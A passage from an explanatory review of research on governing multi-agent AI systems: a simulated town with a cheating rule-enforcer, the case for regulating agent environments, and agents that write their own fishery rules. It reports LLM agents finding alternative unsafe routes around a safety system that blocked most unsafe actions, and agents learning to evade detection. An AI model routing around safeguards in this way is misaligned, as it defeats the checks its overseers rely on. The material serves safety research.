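Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested what happens when the enforcer cheats. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the central computer that enforced the rules. When that organisation was dishonest, its computer let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation held the record and checked it independently, the same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers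 designed this shared-record protocol themselves, although they registered their plans in advance and published the data. The agents also had no way to attack the protocol itself.

### The case for regulating the environment

Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that shaping the conditions in which agents interact deserves as much investment as aligning individual models. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a full catch. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. Agents that follow good values could lose out in the same way to agents that don't. No developer can fix this by improving its own model, because other people's agents will share the environment. The simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which users copied whichever agents earned more, supports this worry for large groups.

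Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe models, but they argue that an environment must also withstand agents that nobody has made safe. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make a related case for designing markets for agents deliberately, for example with auctions that allocate resources fairly, before such markets emerge by accident.

It isn't clear who would make the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, but that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. The dishonest computer in the simulated town illustrates why agents' owners might not want one of the parties to enforce the rules.

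### Agents that adapt to the rules

One objection to enforcement is that capable agents will find ways around any rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that used tools to carry out customers' transactions. A safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study in one domain, but it shows that the share of unsafe actions blocked can be a poor measure of safety.

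Penalties deter agents less once they learn to avoid detection. If colluding firms hide the evidence and the chance of detection falls from 25% to 5%, the penalty in the earlier example has to rise from 400 to 2,000 to deter them. A lock is harder to get around, because understanding it doesn't help an agent open it. But an agent can still copy the locked file, edit the copy, and persuade others to use that version, so a designer who relies on prevention has to block every route to the same result.

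In the simulated town, the agents adapted surprisingly little. They kept reporting crimes to the dishonest computer even though it ignored them, and none proposed expelling an agent of the organisation that cheated. The runs were short and used one family of models, so they are weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

Rules can also adapt. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents share a fishery, write rules as short computer programs, and vote on them. The environment enforces the winning rules automatically. Being able to write their own rules raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there weren't enough fish to keep everybody alive. Without stored supplies, the agents then had to reduce what they needed or let some members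 starve.
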